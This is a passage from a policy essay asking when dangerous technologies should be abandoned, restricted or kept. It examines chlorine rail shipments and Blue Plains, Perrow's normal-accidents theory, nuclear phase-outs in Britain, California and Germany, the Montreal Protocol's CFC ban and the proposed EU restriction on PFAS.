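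The people along the detour had a separate complaint because they would have lived beside a danger they had no part in accepting, as the residents around the port of Beirut did, and they could not vote for Washington's council. That is a good reason to give the decision to a government that answers both to them and to Washington's residents, provided that government makes a decision.

The federal government later took a similar approach. A November 2008 rule requires railways to compare the practicable routes for their most dangerous cargo each year, using at least 27 risk factors, and to choose the one with the least overall risk. The comparison includes the risk to towns on the detour as well as to the city. But the railway makes the comparison itself and pays for any extra miles, and federal officials expected to overrule its choice only in urgent cases.

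### Blue Plains and the end of the journey

Washington had already found a way to eliminate some chlorine trains without rerouting them past other people. Leonnig and Hsu reported in *Fearing Attack, Blue Plains Ceases Toxic Chemical Use* (2001) that the Blue Plains sewage works, four miles from the Capitol, had ten rail cars of toxic chemicals on its site on 11 September 2001. Managers believed that one ruptured car could kill thousands of people within minutes. Ridgley counts seven cars of chlorine in *Water Woes in a Post 9/11 World* (2004). The others may have held sulphur dioxide, which the works also used.

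Military neighbours and campaigners had been asking the works to give up chlorine since 1991, and a permanent conversion was under way and due to finish in December 2002. After the attacks the managers did not want to wait. EPA officials suggested concrete barricades or buried tanks, but the plant's engineers thought these unworkable or too slow, according to a news story republished by AMSA, an association of sewerage agencies. By early November the works had switched to sodium hypochlorite, a bleach somewhat stronger than the household kind, which does not form a poisonous cloud if it spills. The switch took weeks, and the earlier planning must have helped.

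This was inherently safer design, and it was affordable. Among the large sewage works that the GAO, Congress's audit office, examined in 2007, converting from chlorine gas cost between about $650,000 and just over $13 million each. Even the highest figure is about what CSX expected to spend on detours in four to seven years, although the detours would have covered every shipper's cargo rather than one plant's. Running costs can also rise. The price of bleach later rose enough that Blue Plains commissioned a study of alternatives, including making its own (*Evaluation of Onsite Sodium Hypochlorite Generation at the Blue Plains Advanced Wastewater*).

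Other plants made the same change. Hamberger's 2008 statement cited a count by the Center for American Progress, a think tank, of up to 25 water utilities that had switched from chlorine delivered by rail to bleach, ultraviolet light or another safer treatment. More than 26 million people lived near these utilities and no longer have the hazard nearby, though any one accident could have hurt far fewer. Washington's drinking water plants were slower and planned to stop using chlorine gas only in January 2010, according to DC Water's *DC WASA is Notified of Change in Water Treatment Disinfection* (2009).

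Manufacturers make bleach by combining chlorine with caustic soda, so switching to bleach does not eliminate chlorine altogether. Workers at Graniteville used the same reaction to make the gas left in the punctured tank less dangerous. If a bleach factory receives its chlorine by rail, some of the danger has moved to that factory and the rail line that serves it. No rail journey is needed when the factory is next to the plant that makes the chlorine, or when a water works makes bleach on site from salt.

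### Vinyl chloride after East Palestine

Waterworks could give up chlorine gas because they had other ways to get clean water. Vinyl chloride, a flammable gas that causes cancer, is harder to replace because manufacturers need it to make PVC, the plastic in many pipes and window frames.

On 3 February 2023 a Norfolk Southern train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. Five of the derailed tank cars held vinyl chloride. Three days later, officials feared an explosion and had crews release and burn the chemical, which sent a column of black smoke over the town. Federal investigators concluded in 2024 that the burning had been unnecessary.

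If carrying vinyl chloride were banned, companies could still produce PVC by making it where they make the gas, as DuPont did with its pesticide. That would spare towns along the railway, but it would not protect the factory's workers and neighbours. Plants that now depend on deliveries might have to close or move.

American regulators have so far only begun to review vinyl chloride. In December 2024 the EPA named it a high-priority substance, which requires the agency to evaluate the chemical's risks but does not restrict the chemical. The evaluation is due by December 2027, or by June 2028 if the agency uses the six-month extension the law allows. If the agency finds an unreasonable risk, it must write a rule, which could restrict manufacture, distribution or particular uses.

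## Nuclear power and the claim that some systems should be abandoned

Better storage, smaller stocks or safer rail switches could have prevented the disasters at Beirut, Bhopal and Graniteville. The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies cannot be made safe by such fixes, because accidents follow from how they work and no organisation could run them reliably enough. Nuclear power was his main example. If he was right, premise 3 of the argument from failed governance is true of nuclear power even in countries with honest inspectors and careful engineers. Premise 4 is harder to satisfy than in the earlier cases, because a country that gives up its reactors has to replace a great deal of electricity.

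### Why Perrow expected accidents

Perrow, in *Normal accidents* (1984), argues that accidents are inevitable in technologies that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that separate failures can combine in ways nobody expected, and tight coupling means that trouble in one part quickly affects the others, with little slack. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a research company is complex but loosely coupled, so its staff can usually stop and work out what has gone wrong. In a system with both features, operators do not understand the problem and have no time to find out.

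Perrow developed the theory after the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Ohio University's *Book Review* sets out his account. On 28 March 1979 two cooling pumps stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from a seal and caused a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but they were pushing against valves that somebody had closed during maintenance two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown this. As heat built up in the reactor, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure and stuck open. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

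All of this took thirteen seconds. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out 32,000 gallons of water, a third of the reactor's coolant. The operators followed standard procedure and cut back the emergency cooling water, because their instruments suggested that part of the system was about to overfill. Some of the fuel melted. Hydrogen later exploded inside the containment building, producing about half the pressure the building could withstand. A presidential commission mainly blamed the operators, but Perrow thought nobody could reasonably have expected them to know about the four failures.

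The usual response to such an accident is to add a backup. Perrow warned that a backup can itself fail and gives the other parts more ways to interact. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, a safety committee had insisted on adding a piece of zirconium as a safety device, which was not on the blueprints. The coolant tore it loose, it blocked the flow, and some of the fuel melted. Backups can also make people overconfident. NASA's managers launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather partly because a second rubber seal stood behind the first, but the first seal's failure led the second to fail.

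Better management of a tightly coupled plant would have to meet two conflicting demands. Operators have to follow central procedures exactly, because an improvised step can spread trouble through the plant. But they also need freedom to improvise, because nobody can write a procedure for an unforeseen interaction. Perrow concluded that no organisation could meet both demands.

Perrow used "normal" to mean inevitable, not frequent. American nuclear plants filed about 3,000 reports of unusual events a year. He estimated that a tenth of these were accidents, and that 5 to 10 per cent of the accidents, or 15 to 30 a year, involved unexpected interactions. None of them had hurt the public. The theory therefore explains why failures will sometimes get past every safeguard, but not how often they will cause a catastrophe.

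Perrow answered that the industry was too young for anyone to know. At the time of the Three Mile Island accident, reactors as large as the one involved had run for fewer than 35 reactor-years in total. Even if such reactors had a serious accident every 35 reactor-years on average, the chance of having none in the first 35 would be better than one in three.

The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents have severely damaged the core of a large commercial plant: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. With about 440 reactors in operation, that rate would mean one such accident every fifteen years. Three events are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every five years to one every seventy. At any rate in that range, Perrow was right to expect more accidents.

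### Abandon, restrict, or tolerate and improve

Perrow did not want to give up every system prone to these accidents. He placed each one on a chart according to its potential for catastrophe and the cost of the alternatives, then divided the chart into three regions.

| Perrow's advice | Potential for catastrophe | Cost of alternatives | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandon | High | Low | Nuclear power, nuclear weapons |
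| Restrict | Somewhat lower | Higher, but still attractive | Some marine transport, DNA research |
| Tolerate and improve | Low, unless alternatives are very costly | High, unless the potential for catastrophe is low | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining |

Proof that accidents are inevitable is thus not enough to justify abandoning a system. Perrow also considered a system's catastrophic potential and the cost of alternatives, which correspond roughly to premises 1 and 4 of the argument from failed governance. He counted a system as potentially catastrophic if it could kill hundreds of people at once, or shorten or cripple the lives of thousands or millions. He was most concerned about bystanders and future generations, who bear much of the danger for little or no benefit.

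He admitted that his placements were rough judgements, and one of them soon looked doubtful. He had put chemical plants in the mildest category partly because he expected accidents at them to kill hundreds of people rather than thousands. The chemical plant accident at Bhopal killed thousands in December of the year his book came out.

A more serious problem is that Perrow counted only accidents. Coal smoke kills people even when a power station is working as designed, so his chart left those deaths out. He even suggested safer coal-fired plants, along with solar power, as alternatives with no potential for catastrophe. If coal replaces nuclear power, his chart makes nuclear power look much easier to give up than it is.

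### Organisations that rarely fail

Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied to Perrow by studying organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and American aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* lists the features these researchers thought important: leaders who put safety first, staff who train constantly and learn from near misses, and authority for the people closest to a danger to respond to it. The researchers also favoured backups, which Perrow distrusted.

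Perrow's followers and believers in high reliability had trouble settling their dispute because each side could explain the other's evidence. For example, the political scientist Scott Sagan documented near misses with American nuclear weapons, none of which led to an accidental nuclear explosion. Perrow's followers would attribute that to luck, while the other side would credit the safeguards.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), criticise both sides. They point out that accident records do not match Perrow's classification. Commercial aircraft, which he called complex and tightly coupled, crash very rarely, while oil refineries and mines, which he placed in safer parts of his chart of complexity and coupling, have many accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have judged a system's complexity partly by how often it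 failed, which would make the theory circular.

Leveson and colleagues argue that the designers of air traffic control deliberately made it loosely coupled, so it does not refute Perrow either. They divided the sky into sectors with limited contact between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Engineers choose how complex and how tightly coupled to make a system, so it is wrong to treat every nuclear plant as equally dangerous. They can also choose an inherently safer design, as DuPont did when it stopped storing methyl isocyanate.

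This is a good objection to Perrow's claim about nuclear power as a whole, but it is limited because the fuel in any fission reactor keeps producing heat for days after the chain reaction stops, and something has to carry that heat away. Designers can give operators more time to respond, or cool the fuel without pumps, but they cannot stop the fuel from producing heat.

The research on high reliability has a weakness that matters more for premise 3. The researchers picked organisations with good records and studied the aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a pilot who could not land safely usually had somewhere else to go. Their work shows that some organisations can be very reliable, but not that every company and government that might own a reactor will be.

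### Fukushima

An earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011 cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Perrow (2011) returned to the subject within weeks in *Fukushima, risk, and probability*, which listed the warnings that people had ignored. A 30-foot tsunami had struck Japan's west coast as recently as 1993, but the plant's engineers had planned for waves of up to 10.5 feet and thought a 13-foot cliff was high enough. The 2011 wave was between 30 and 46 feet. The emergency generators were reportedly in a basement that could flood. A former director of the plant said that the thought of a tsunami "never crossed my mind". A member of parliament had raised the danger with the plant's owner, Tepco, at least 20 times in 2003.

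Perrow wanted planners to ask what could happen as well as what was likely. That advice would have been useful at Fukushima, where by his account the precautions were cheap. It is less useful when every precaution is expensive, because planners then have to decide which unlikely disasters to take seriously.

Most of the failures on his list were ordinary, more like Beirut than Three Mile Island, where several small faults combined in a way that baffled trained staff. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima and under the same regulator, but its owner had built it on higher ground, and it shut down safely. Fukushima is therefore strong evidence of a governance failure but fairly weak evidence that nobody can run a reactor safely.

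In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, Perrow (2011) relied more on the weakness of regulators. Japan's nuclear safety agency answered to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In the United States, he reported, a senator who received large donations from the industry threatened to halve the regulator's budget unless it carried out fewer inspections, and the regulator complied. Federal inspectors approved Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, shortly after the Bhopal disaster. Nine months later, a leak there sent about 135 people to hospital, and the inspectors then found numerous violations.

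Perrow warned that people can always find some regulatory failure after an accident, so a claim that regulation has failed throughout an industry needs strong evidence of incompetence or collusion. He still concluded that some complex systems are "just too dangerous to exist" (Perrow, 2011). But he also wrote that few nations have the institutions to contain nuclear power's potential for catastrophe, and that European plants, which are mostly state-run, appeared to be safer. If a few nations can contain the danger, the evidence supports keeping reactors out of the others. Such a restriction would be hard to apply because no government is likely to declare itself unfit to run reactors, and because fallout crosses borders.

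### The Flowers report

Some governments have refused to expand nuclear power until a stated problem is solved. In Britain the idea came from the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, whose 1976 report is usually called the Flowers Report after the commission's chairman, the physicist Brian Flowers. The commission did not want to close existing reactors. The environment secretary told Parliament that the commission considered abandoning nuclear fission neither wise nor justified, and that it was broadly satisfied with radiation safety standards (Hansard, 1977).

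The commission recommended that Britain should not commit itself to a large nuclear programme until somebody had shown "beyond reasonable doubt" that a method existed to contain long-lived, highly radioactive waste for the indefinite future (Hansard, 1976). It wrote that it would otherwise be "morally wrong to commit future generations" to the consequences (quoted in Scientists for Global Responsibility, 2019).

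The commission was also worried about plutonium, which a planned generation of reactors would have used as fuel. A terrorist group could make a crude bomb from it, so the state would have to guard it very closely. The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility's *Concerns About the “Plutonium Economy”* quotes the commission on what that might involve, including secret operations, infiltration of suspect groups and monitoring of the public. Such safeguards could do serious harm even if they worked. The commission concluded that a country should not rely on plutonium for its energy unless it had no reasonable alternative.

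In a debate recorded in Hansard's *Nuclear Power and the Environment*, Lord Sherfield complained that opponents of nuclear power wanted complete proof of future safety, which was impossible. That is a fair objection to some of them, but the commission asked for proof beyond reasonable doubt, a standard that criminal courts meet every day. People could also meet its condition during the halt, because geologists can study how to bury waste without new reactors.

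In 1977 the British government accepted that it had to deal with nuclear waste before starting a large additional nuclear programme. *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006), by the official committee CoRWM, reported that Britain had "sought but failed" to find a long-term solution. In 2008 the government decided to support new nuclear plants anyway, because it expected deep burial to deal with the waste eventually. Envirotec's *MPs warn of dangerous delays and soaring costs at Sellafield* (2025) reports that the burial site, once due by 2040, is now unlikely before the late 2050s. In July 2025 the government approved the final investment in another large plant, Sizewell C. A month later, the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *UK calls the plan to build nuclear waste storage facility "unachievable"* (2025) reported that government infrastructure reviewers had rated the burial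 project red, meaning it cannot succeed as currently planned, and had put its possible cost at up to £54 billion.

Britain did not clearly break the condition, because the wording is ambiguous. The commission asked for proof that a method exists but did not say that Britain had to have its own site, and Finland has since dug a deep repository for spent fuel. Some 23 years after his report, Flowers himself said in Nuclear Engineering International's *Setting out a UK disposal strategy* that Britain already had so much waste that building more or fewer reactors would hardly change the problem. If he was right, the waste is a strong reason to build a repository but a weaker reason to refuse new plants than it was in 1976.

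### California's moratorium

California put a similar condition into law in 1976. The state may not permit a new nuclear plant until its energy commission finds that the federal government has approved a technology for permanently disposing of high-level waste. The law also sets a related condition on reprocessing spent fuel. Pacific Gas & Electric, a power company, challenged the law, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1983.

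The court's reason was economic. Only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, but states may decide whether a plant makes economic sense. Nobody could calculate the cost of a plant without knowing what would happen to its waste. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications (2026) reports that the energy commission has never found the disposal condition met. The federal government was supposed to start collecting spent fuel by 1998. It chose a site at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, but the project has had persistent technical, legal and managerial problems.

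California cannot meet the moratorium's condition itself. The state depends on the federal government, which has failed to meet the condition for decades, so after fifty years the moratorium is hard to distinguish from a prohibition.

In 2026 a state lawmaker, Lisa Calderon, introduced a bill to lift California's nuclear moratorium, but ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026) reports that her colleagues turned the bill into a study of advanced reactors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the amended bill on 30 September (Newsroom America, 2026), so the moratorium remains in force. The state's last nuclear plant, Diablo Canyon, produces just under 9 per cent of the electricity generated in California, and its two reactors are due to close by 2029 and 2030. Newsom said in August that he would not extend their lives (Baustin, 2026, *Gavin Newsom says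 he won’t extend operations for California’s sole nuclear power plant*).

The waste problem is no closer to being solved than when the law passed, but *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (Penn, 2026) found that lawmakers were much less worried about it. Their main concern is now the state's goal of getting all its electricity from clean sources by 2045. In the argument from failed governance, premise 3 looks much the same as before, but premise 4 has become harder to defend. The law cannot take this into account because its only conditions concern spent fuel.

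### The German Ethics Commission

Germany decided to close reactors that were already running. Angela Merkel's government had extended their operating lives in 2010, but it ordered the oldest ones offline within days of the Fukushima accident. It then appointed an Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply, whose 17 members included scientists, politicians, church leaders and a chemical company's chief executive. In May 2011 the commission recommended ending nuclear power within ten years.

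Its members disagreed about why. Some took the categorical position that certain harms rule out a technology, whatever its benefits. They held that a nuclear accident could do harm with no clear limit in space or time, and that multiplying such harm by a small probability was the wrong way to judge it. Fukushima had also shown that experts could be wrong about what was possible, even in a technologically advanced country.

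Others took the comparative position that every source of energy carries some danger, so people have to weigh nuclear power against the alternatives, taking into account effects such as those on health, the climate and the economy. They concluded that Germany could replace its reactors with renewable energy and greater efficiency at lower risk, so both groups could support a phase-out.

The agreement was politically valuable, and parliament approved the phase-out by a large majority that June. But the two arguments have different weak points. The categorical argument doesn't need premise 4, because it holds that no benefit could outweigh the danger. That exposes it to Sunstein's objection that the alternatives may also threaten unbounded harm, as burning coal does through climate change. It also fits awkwardly with a ten-year timetable, since it is hard to see how a smoother transition could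 justify another decade of danger if no benefit can.

The comparative argument is compatible with a timetable for closing reactors, but it depends on what replaces them. Wind and solar power were growing in Germany anyway, so each reactor that closed early removed electricity that could have displaced coal.

### The measured cost of the phase-out

The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated the effect of closing the reactors in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022). They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records to predict how much each power plant would produce under given conditions. They then estimated what the plants would have done if the closed reactors had kept running, and worked out the difference in pollution, deaths and costs. Simply comparing the years before and after 2011 would have been misleading, because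 demand, fuel prices and renewable energy were changing too.

"The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out" examines the closure of roughly half of Germany's nuclear capacity and finds that coal plants and net imports of electricity replaced most of the lost power. The published version estimates that the closures cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly from the value of lives lost to air pollution. A widely quoted 2019 working-paper version gave a higher estimate of about $12 billion a year, and put the extra deaths at about 1,100 a year.

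A rough calculation shows how dangerous the reactors would have to be to justify that cost. Suppose that ten reactors closed, and that a severe accident would cost €500 billion, well above the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima. At the worldwide rate of three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, closing them avoids an expected loss of €750 million a year. At the highest statistically plausible rate, it avoids about €2.2 billion a year. Both figures are below the lowest estimate of what the closures cost. At the historical rate, an accident would have to cost about €2 trillion for the closures to break even. A supporter of the categorical position would answer that nobody can put an upper limit on the damage, but the case for closing the reactors then depends on the possibility of an accident far worse than Fukushima.

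The estimate has other weaknesses. It assumes that renewable energy would have grown just as fast without the phase-out, but some supporters of the phase-out believe it sped up that growth. If they are right, the true cost is lower. The European Union also caps carbon emissions from power stations, so extra emissions in Germany may have led to cuts elsewhere. Those cuts would reduce the climate part of the cost, but not the harm to people who breathe the smoke. Some of the imported electricity also came from other countries' reactors, so Germany moved some of the danger to its neighbours.

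Comparisons of deaths per unit of electricity point the same way. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, a research site, puts the toll at about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, 18 for oil, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power. Wind and solar power are about as safe as nuclear. (A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.)

Critics reasonably object that the nuclear figure counts only 433 deaths from Chernobyl, while estimates of the eventual cancer deaths run into the thousands or tens of thousands. The figure does include about 2,300 deaths from Fukushima, nearly all caused by the stress of evacuation rather than radiation. Counting 60,000 deaths from Chernobyl would raise the rate for nuclear power to about 0.6, still well below the rate for gas and about a fortieth of the rate for coal.

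Two other objections are stronger. An average over past years cannot include an accident that has not happened yet, which was Perrow's point about the industry's youth. It also leaves out harm other than death, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes around Fukushima. The figure for coal, meanwhile, comes from models of air pollution and depends on how clean the plants are and how many people live nearby. All of this together is far too little to close the eight-hundredfold gap between coal and nuclear power. That gap is a reason to close coal plants first, but it is a weak objection to closing reactors in a country that can replace them with wind and solar power and has no coal left to displace.

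### Governments change their minds

Several governments have recently reversed or softened their refusals. In May 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed a 2003 law that required a nuclear phase-out, and Denmark's government announced that it would study modern reactors, forty years after the country ruled out nuclear power. Taiwan closed its last reactor the same month. A majority voted to restart it in an August referendum, but turnout was too low for the result to count. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the Trump administration has committed $80 billion to the nuclear industry, and that lawmakers in three US states besides California have proposed easing their limits on nuclear power.

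These reversals do not show that the original decisions were wrong. Governments had become more worried about the climate, imported gas and rising demand for electricity, all of which increase the disadvantages of going without nuclear power. There was no new evidence that reactors were simpler or regulators more independent than previously thought.

Lifting a ban on building reactors is much easier than undoing a decision to close them. Belgium still had reactors to keep open, but Germany shut its last three in April 2023. In January 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called the phase-out a serious strategic mistake. By then demolition crews had blown up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen, once one of the country's largest nuclear plants.

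## CFCs and PFAS, and bans that spare essential uses

Governments can ban a chemical for some uses and allow it for others, which they cannot do with a nuclear reactor, because its electricity supplies hospitals and hair salons alike. American regulators took chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer, out of most hairsprays in 1978 but left them in some inhalers until 2013. In between, the world's governments agreed to stop making CFCs almost completely. That agreement is the best-known success in ending production of anything worldwide, so it is the best evidence for premise 5 of the argument from failed governance, that people can enforce a decision to go without a technology.

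### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Refrigerators of the 1920s contained gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. In 1928, American chemists began developing CFCs as a safer replacement, since they did not burn and were barely toxic. Manufacturers later used CFCs to propel sprays, blow foam and clean circuit boards.

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were dangerous because they were so stable. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it on and can then react with another ozone molecule. A single chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules this way. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause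 more skin cancer.

Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone caused by CFCs. The hypothesis relied on laboratory chemistry and computer models, and the forecasts kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at 16.5 per cent in 1979, 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. The American ban on most CFC aerosols was easy to justify even on such evidence, because a pump or another propellant would do the same job. Premise 3 hardly mattered here, because people released CFCs by using the cans as intended, and no safeguard had to fail for the harm to occur.

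In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. No model had predicted this, and scientists still disagreed about the cause when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Two weeks later, researchers who had flown through the ozone hole announced strong evidence that chlorine was responsible. The treaty at first required industrial countries only to halve their production and use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, which suited the state of knowledge. The parties agreed to a full phase-out in 1990, when the evidence was much firmer.

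CFC producers had resisted controls for a decade, but in September 1986 an American industry group, and then DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits. They feared that Congress would otherwise restrict American firms alone and leave the market to European competitors. CFCs were also a cheap commodity that brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue. New substitutes could sell for more, but few customers would buy them while CFCs were available. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs.

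DuPont had largely given up its research on substitutes around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely. That matters for premise 4, the acceptable loss. An industry may lack a substitute because none is possible, or because nobody has had a reason to look for one.

### Bringing in every country

A ban that covered only some countries would have moved production to the others. Parties to the protocol therefore had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside it, and later stop exporting to them, so a country that stayed out lost customers and suppliers. China and India objected that rich countries had done most of the damage and were asking poorer ones to pay for more expensive chemicals. In 1990 the parties set up the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay the extra cost of converting factories in developing countries. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India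 in 1992. Industrial countries had to end CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

The parties can also change the rules without negotiating a new treaty. They can speed up the timetable for a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, with majorities among both rich and poor countries, and the result binds all parties. To add a new chemical, they need an amendment, which each country has to ratify.

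Reported production of CFCs for uses the protocol controls has fallen from about a million tonnes a year in the late 1980s to almost nothing. According to the UN weather agency's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole. Under current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Those dates come from a 2022 assessment, and the next full one is due at the end of 2026.

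Single years are a poor guide to this recovery. The ozone deficit in the 2025 hole peaked at 36.7 million tons, over a quarter below the 1990–2010 average, according to WMO (2026). A year later the hole reached 10.5 million square miles, the largest in a decade, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, attributes the greater loss to weather and considers the long-term recovery still on track.

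Enforcement has been imperfect. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one of the main CFCs had been rising since about 2012, though every country had officially stopped making it. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Scientists could detect the cheating because CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere and monitoring stations can measure them from thousands of miles away. A ban on an activity that leaves no such trace would be much harder to enforce.

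The protocol's negotiators deliberately left a larger gap. They did not limit CFCs and related gases that factories use as feedstock (raw material for other chemicals), because they assumed that very little would escape. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that more is escaping than expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that these emissions, together with space debris, could delay the recovery of the ozone layer by up to a decade.

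### The essential-use test

In 1992, when the parties brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996, they also agreed on how to grant exceptions. A use of CFCs counted as essential only if it met both of these conditions:

- It was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including its cultural and intellectual life.
- No alternative was technically and economically feasible and acceptable for health and the environment.

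Even then, production could continue only if users had taken all economically feasible steps to reduce their use and emissions of CFCs, and if stockpiled and recycled CFCs could not meet the need. Governments nominated uses, a technical panel reviewed them, and the parties approved a quantity for a set period.

The test put the burden of proof on the user. It applied to the use of CFCs in a product rather than to the product itself. Cooling an office or an operating theatre might serve society well, but using CFCs to do it did not qualify if another coolant would work.

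Asthma inhalers did qualify. A metered-dose inhaler uses a propellant to deliver a measured puff of medicine, and in 1992 that propellant was a CFC. Patients could not switch to a spray pump, and a new propellant needed years of safety tests and clinical trials. The first CFC-free version went on sale in the mid-1990s. As regulators approved more of them, CFC inhalers for one drug after another stopped meeting the second condition, and the exempted quantities shrank. The United States ended sales of CFC inhalers for albuterol, the most common asthma drug, at the end of 2008, and of the last remaining types five years later. The parties granted the final exemption, to China, for 2015.

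American patients paid part of the cost. The new albuterol inhalers were under patent, while the old ones had cheap generic versions, and the average insured patient's payment per prescription rose from about $14 in 2004 to $25 just after the ban. An alternative that is feasible for society can still burden people with little money.

The inhaler exemption ended on schedule partly because countries had to renew it publicly and specify a quantity each time. Chemicals used as feedstock had a standing exemption with no cap, and their emissions are now one of the treaty's main problems.

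### Substitutes with a different hazard

Most of the new inhalers used hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which also replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases.

| Coolant | Main advantage | Main remaining hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonia, sulphur dioxide | Effective and cheap | Poisonous when they leak |
| CFCs | Not flammable, very low toxicity | Destroy ozone and warm the climate |
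| HCFCs | Destroy much less ozone | Still destroy some, and warm the climate |
| HFCs | Do not deplete ozone | Warm the climate |
| HFOs | Cause very little warming | Some break down into a persistent acid |

This is the standard example of a countervailing risk, but it does not show that the CFC ban was a mistake. Over a century, a tonne of the most common HFC warms the climate about as much as 1,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with more than 10,000 tonnes for the CFC it mainly replaced. The substitute was therefore better for both the ozone layer and the climate, but it became a serious problem because people kept buying more air conditioners.

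The parties dealt with HFCs through the same treaty. Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, rich countries are to cut their use by 85 per cent by 2036, and developing countries by 80 or 85 per cent in the 2040s. WMO counts 164 ratifications. The 2022 assessment estimated that the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission. Adding HFCs was relatively easy because the treaty already had a fund, reporting rules and annual meetings. If no institution had administered the CFC ban, nobody would have been responsible for the HFCs that replaced CFCs.

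### Chemicals that do not go away

Under European regulators' definition, the acid in the table's last row is one of the per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances, or PFAS. Carbon-fluorine bonds make these chemicals resistant to heat, water and grease, and also to almost all the natural processes that break down other chemicals. Manufacturers put them in raincoats, pans, food packaging, firefighting foam and computer chips.

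The longer a chemical persists in the environment, the less safeguards can achieve. Suppose factories release 100 tonnes of a chemical every year. If half of what is in the environment breaks down each year, the total levels off at about 200 tonnes, and halving the releases brings it down to about 100 within a few years. If none breaks down, the total reaches 5,000 tonnes after fifty years. Halving the releases then only slows the growth to 50 tonnes a year, and even a complete ban leaves the 5,000 tonnes in the environment. CFCs fall between these cases, since sunlight in the stratosphere destroys them over decades, which is why the ozone layer can recover.

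Water companies can filter many PFAS out of drinking water, at considerable expense, but nobody can filter the soil or the sea. Rules for careful handling cannot recover what has already escaped, and even very good ones let the total grow. This makes premise 3 easier to satisfy. Safeguards for ammonium nitrate have to fail badly before anyone is hurt, but small, ordinary leaks of a chemical that never breaks down will hurt people if they continue for long enough.

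A chemical could last for ever and do no harm, so persistence alone does not establish premise 1, that the harm is severe. Studies have linked certain PFAS to cancer, infertility and hormonal disorders. Huppe (2026), in *EU failing to protect consumers from ‘forever chemicals’*, gives an estimate of €52 billion to €84 billion a year for the related healthcare costs in Europe. But scientists have closely studied only a small share of the class. The argument for restricting the rest is that if one proves harmful in thirty years, people will be unable to recover what they have already released.

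Restricting one PFAS at a time has also led to poor substitutes. DuPont replaced PFOA, which it had used to make non-stick coatings, with a related compound called GenX. The European Union later listed GenX as a substance of very high concern too.

### Europe's proposed restriction

In January 2023 Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway proposed that the European Union restrict the whole class of PFAS. The law firm CMS, in *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*, puts the number of these chemicals at about 14,000. The European Court of Auditors, in *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026), counts about 10,000, of which companies make and use more than 1,400. The auditors also found that a third of member states carry out no checks to enforce existing PFAS restrictions under chemicals law.

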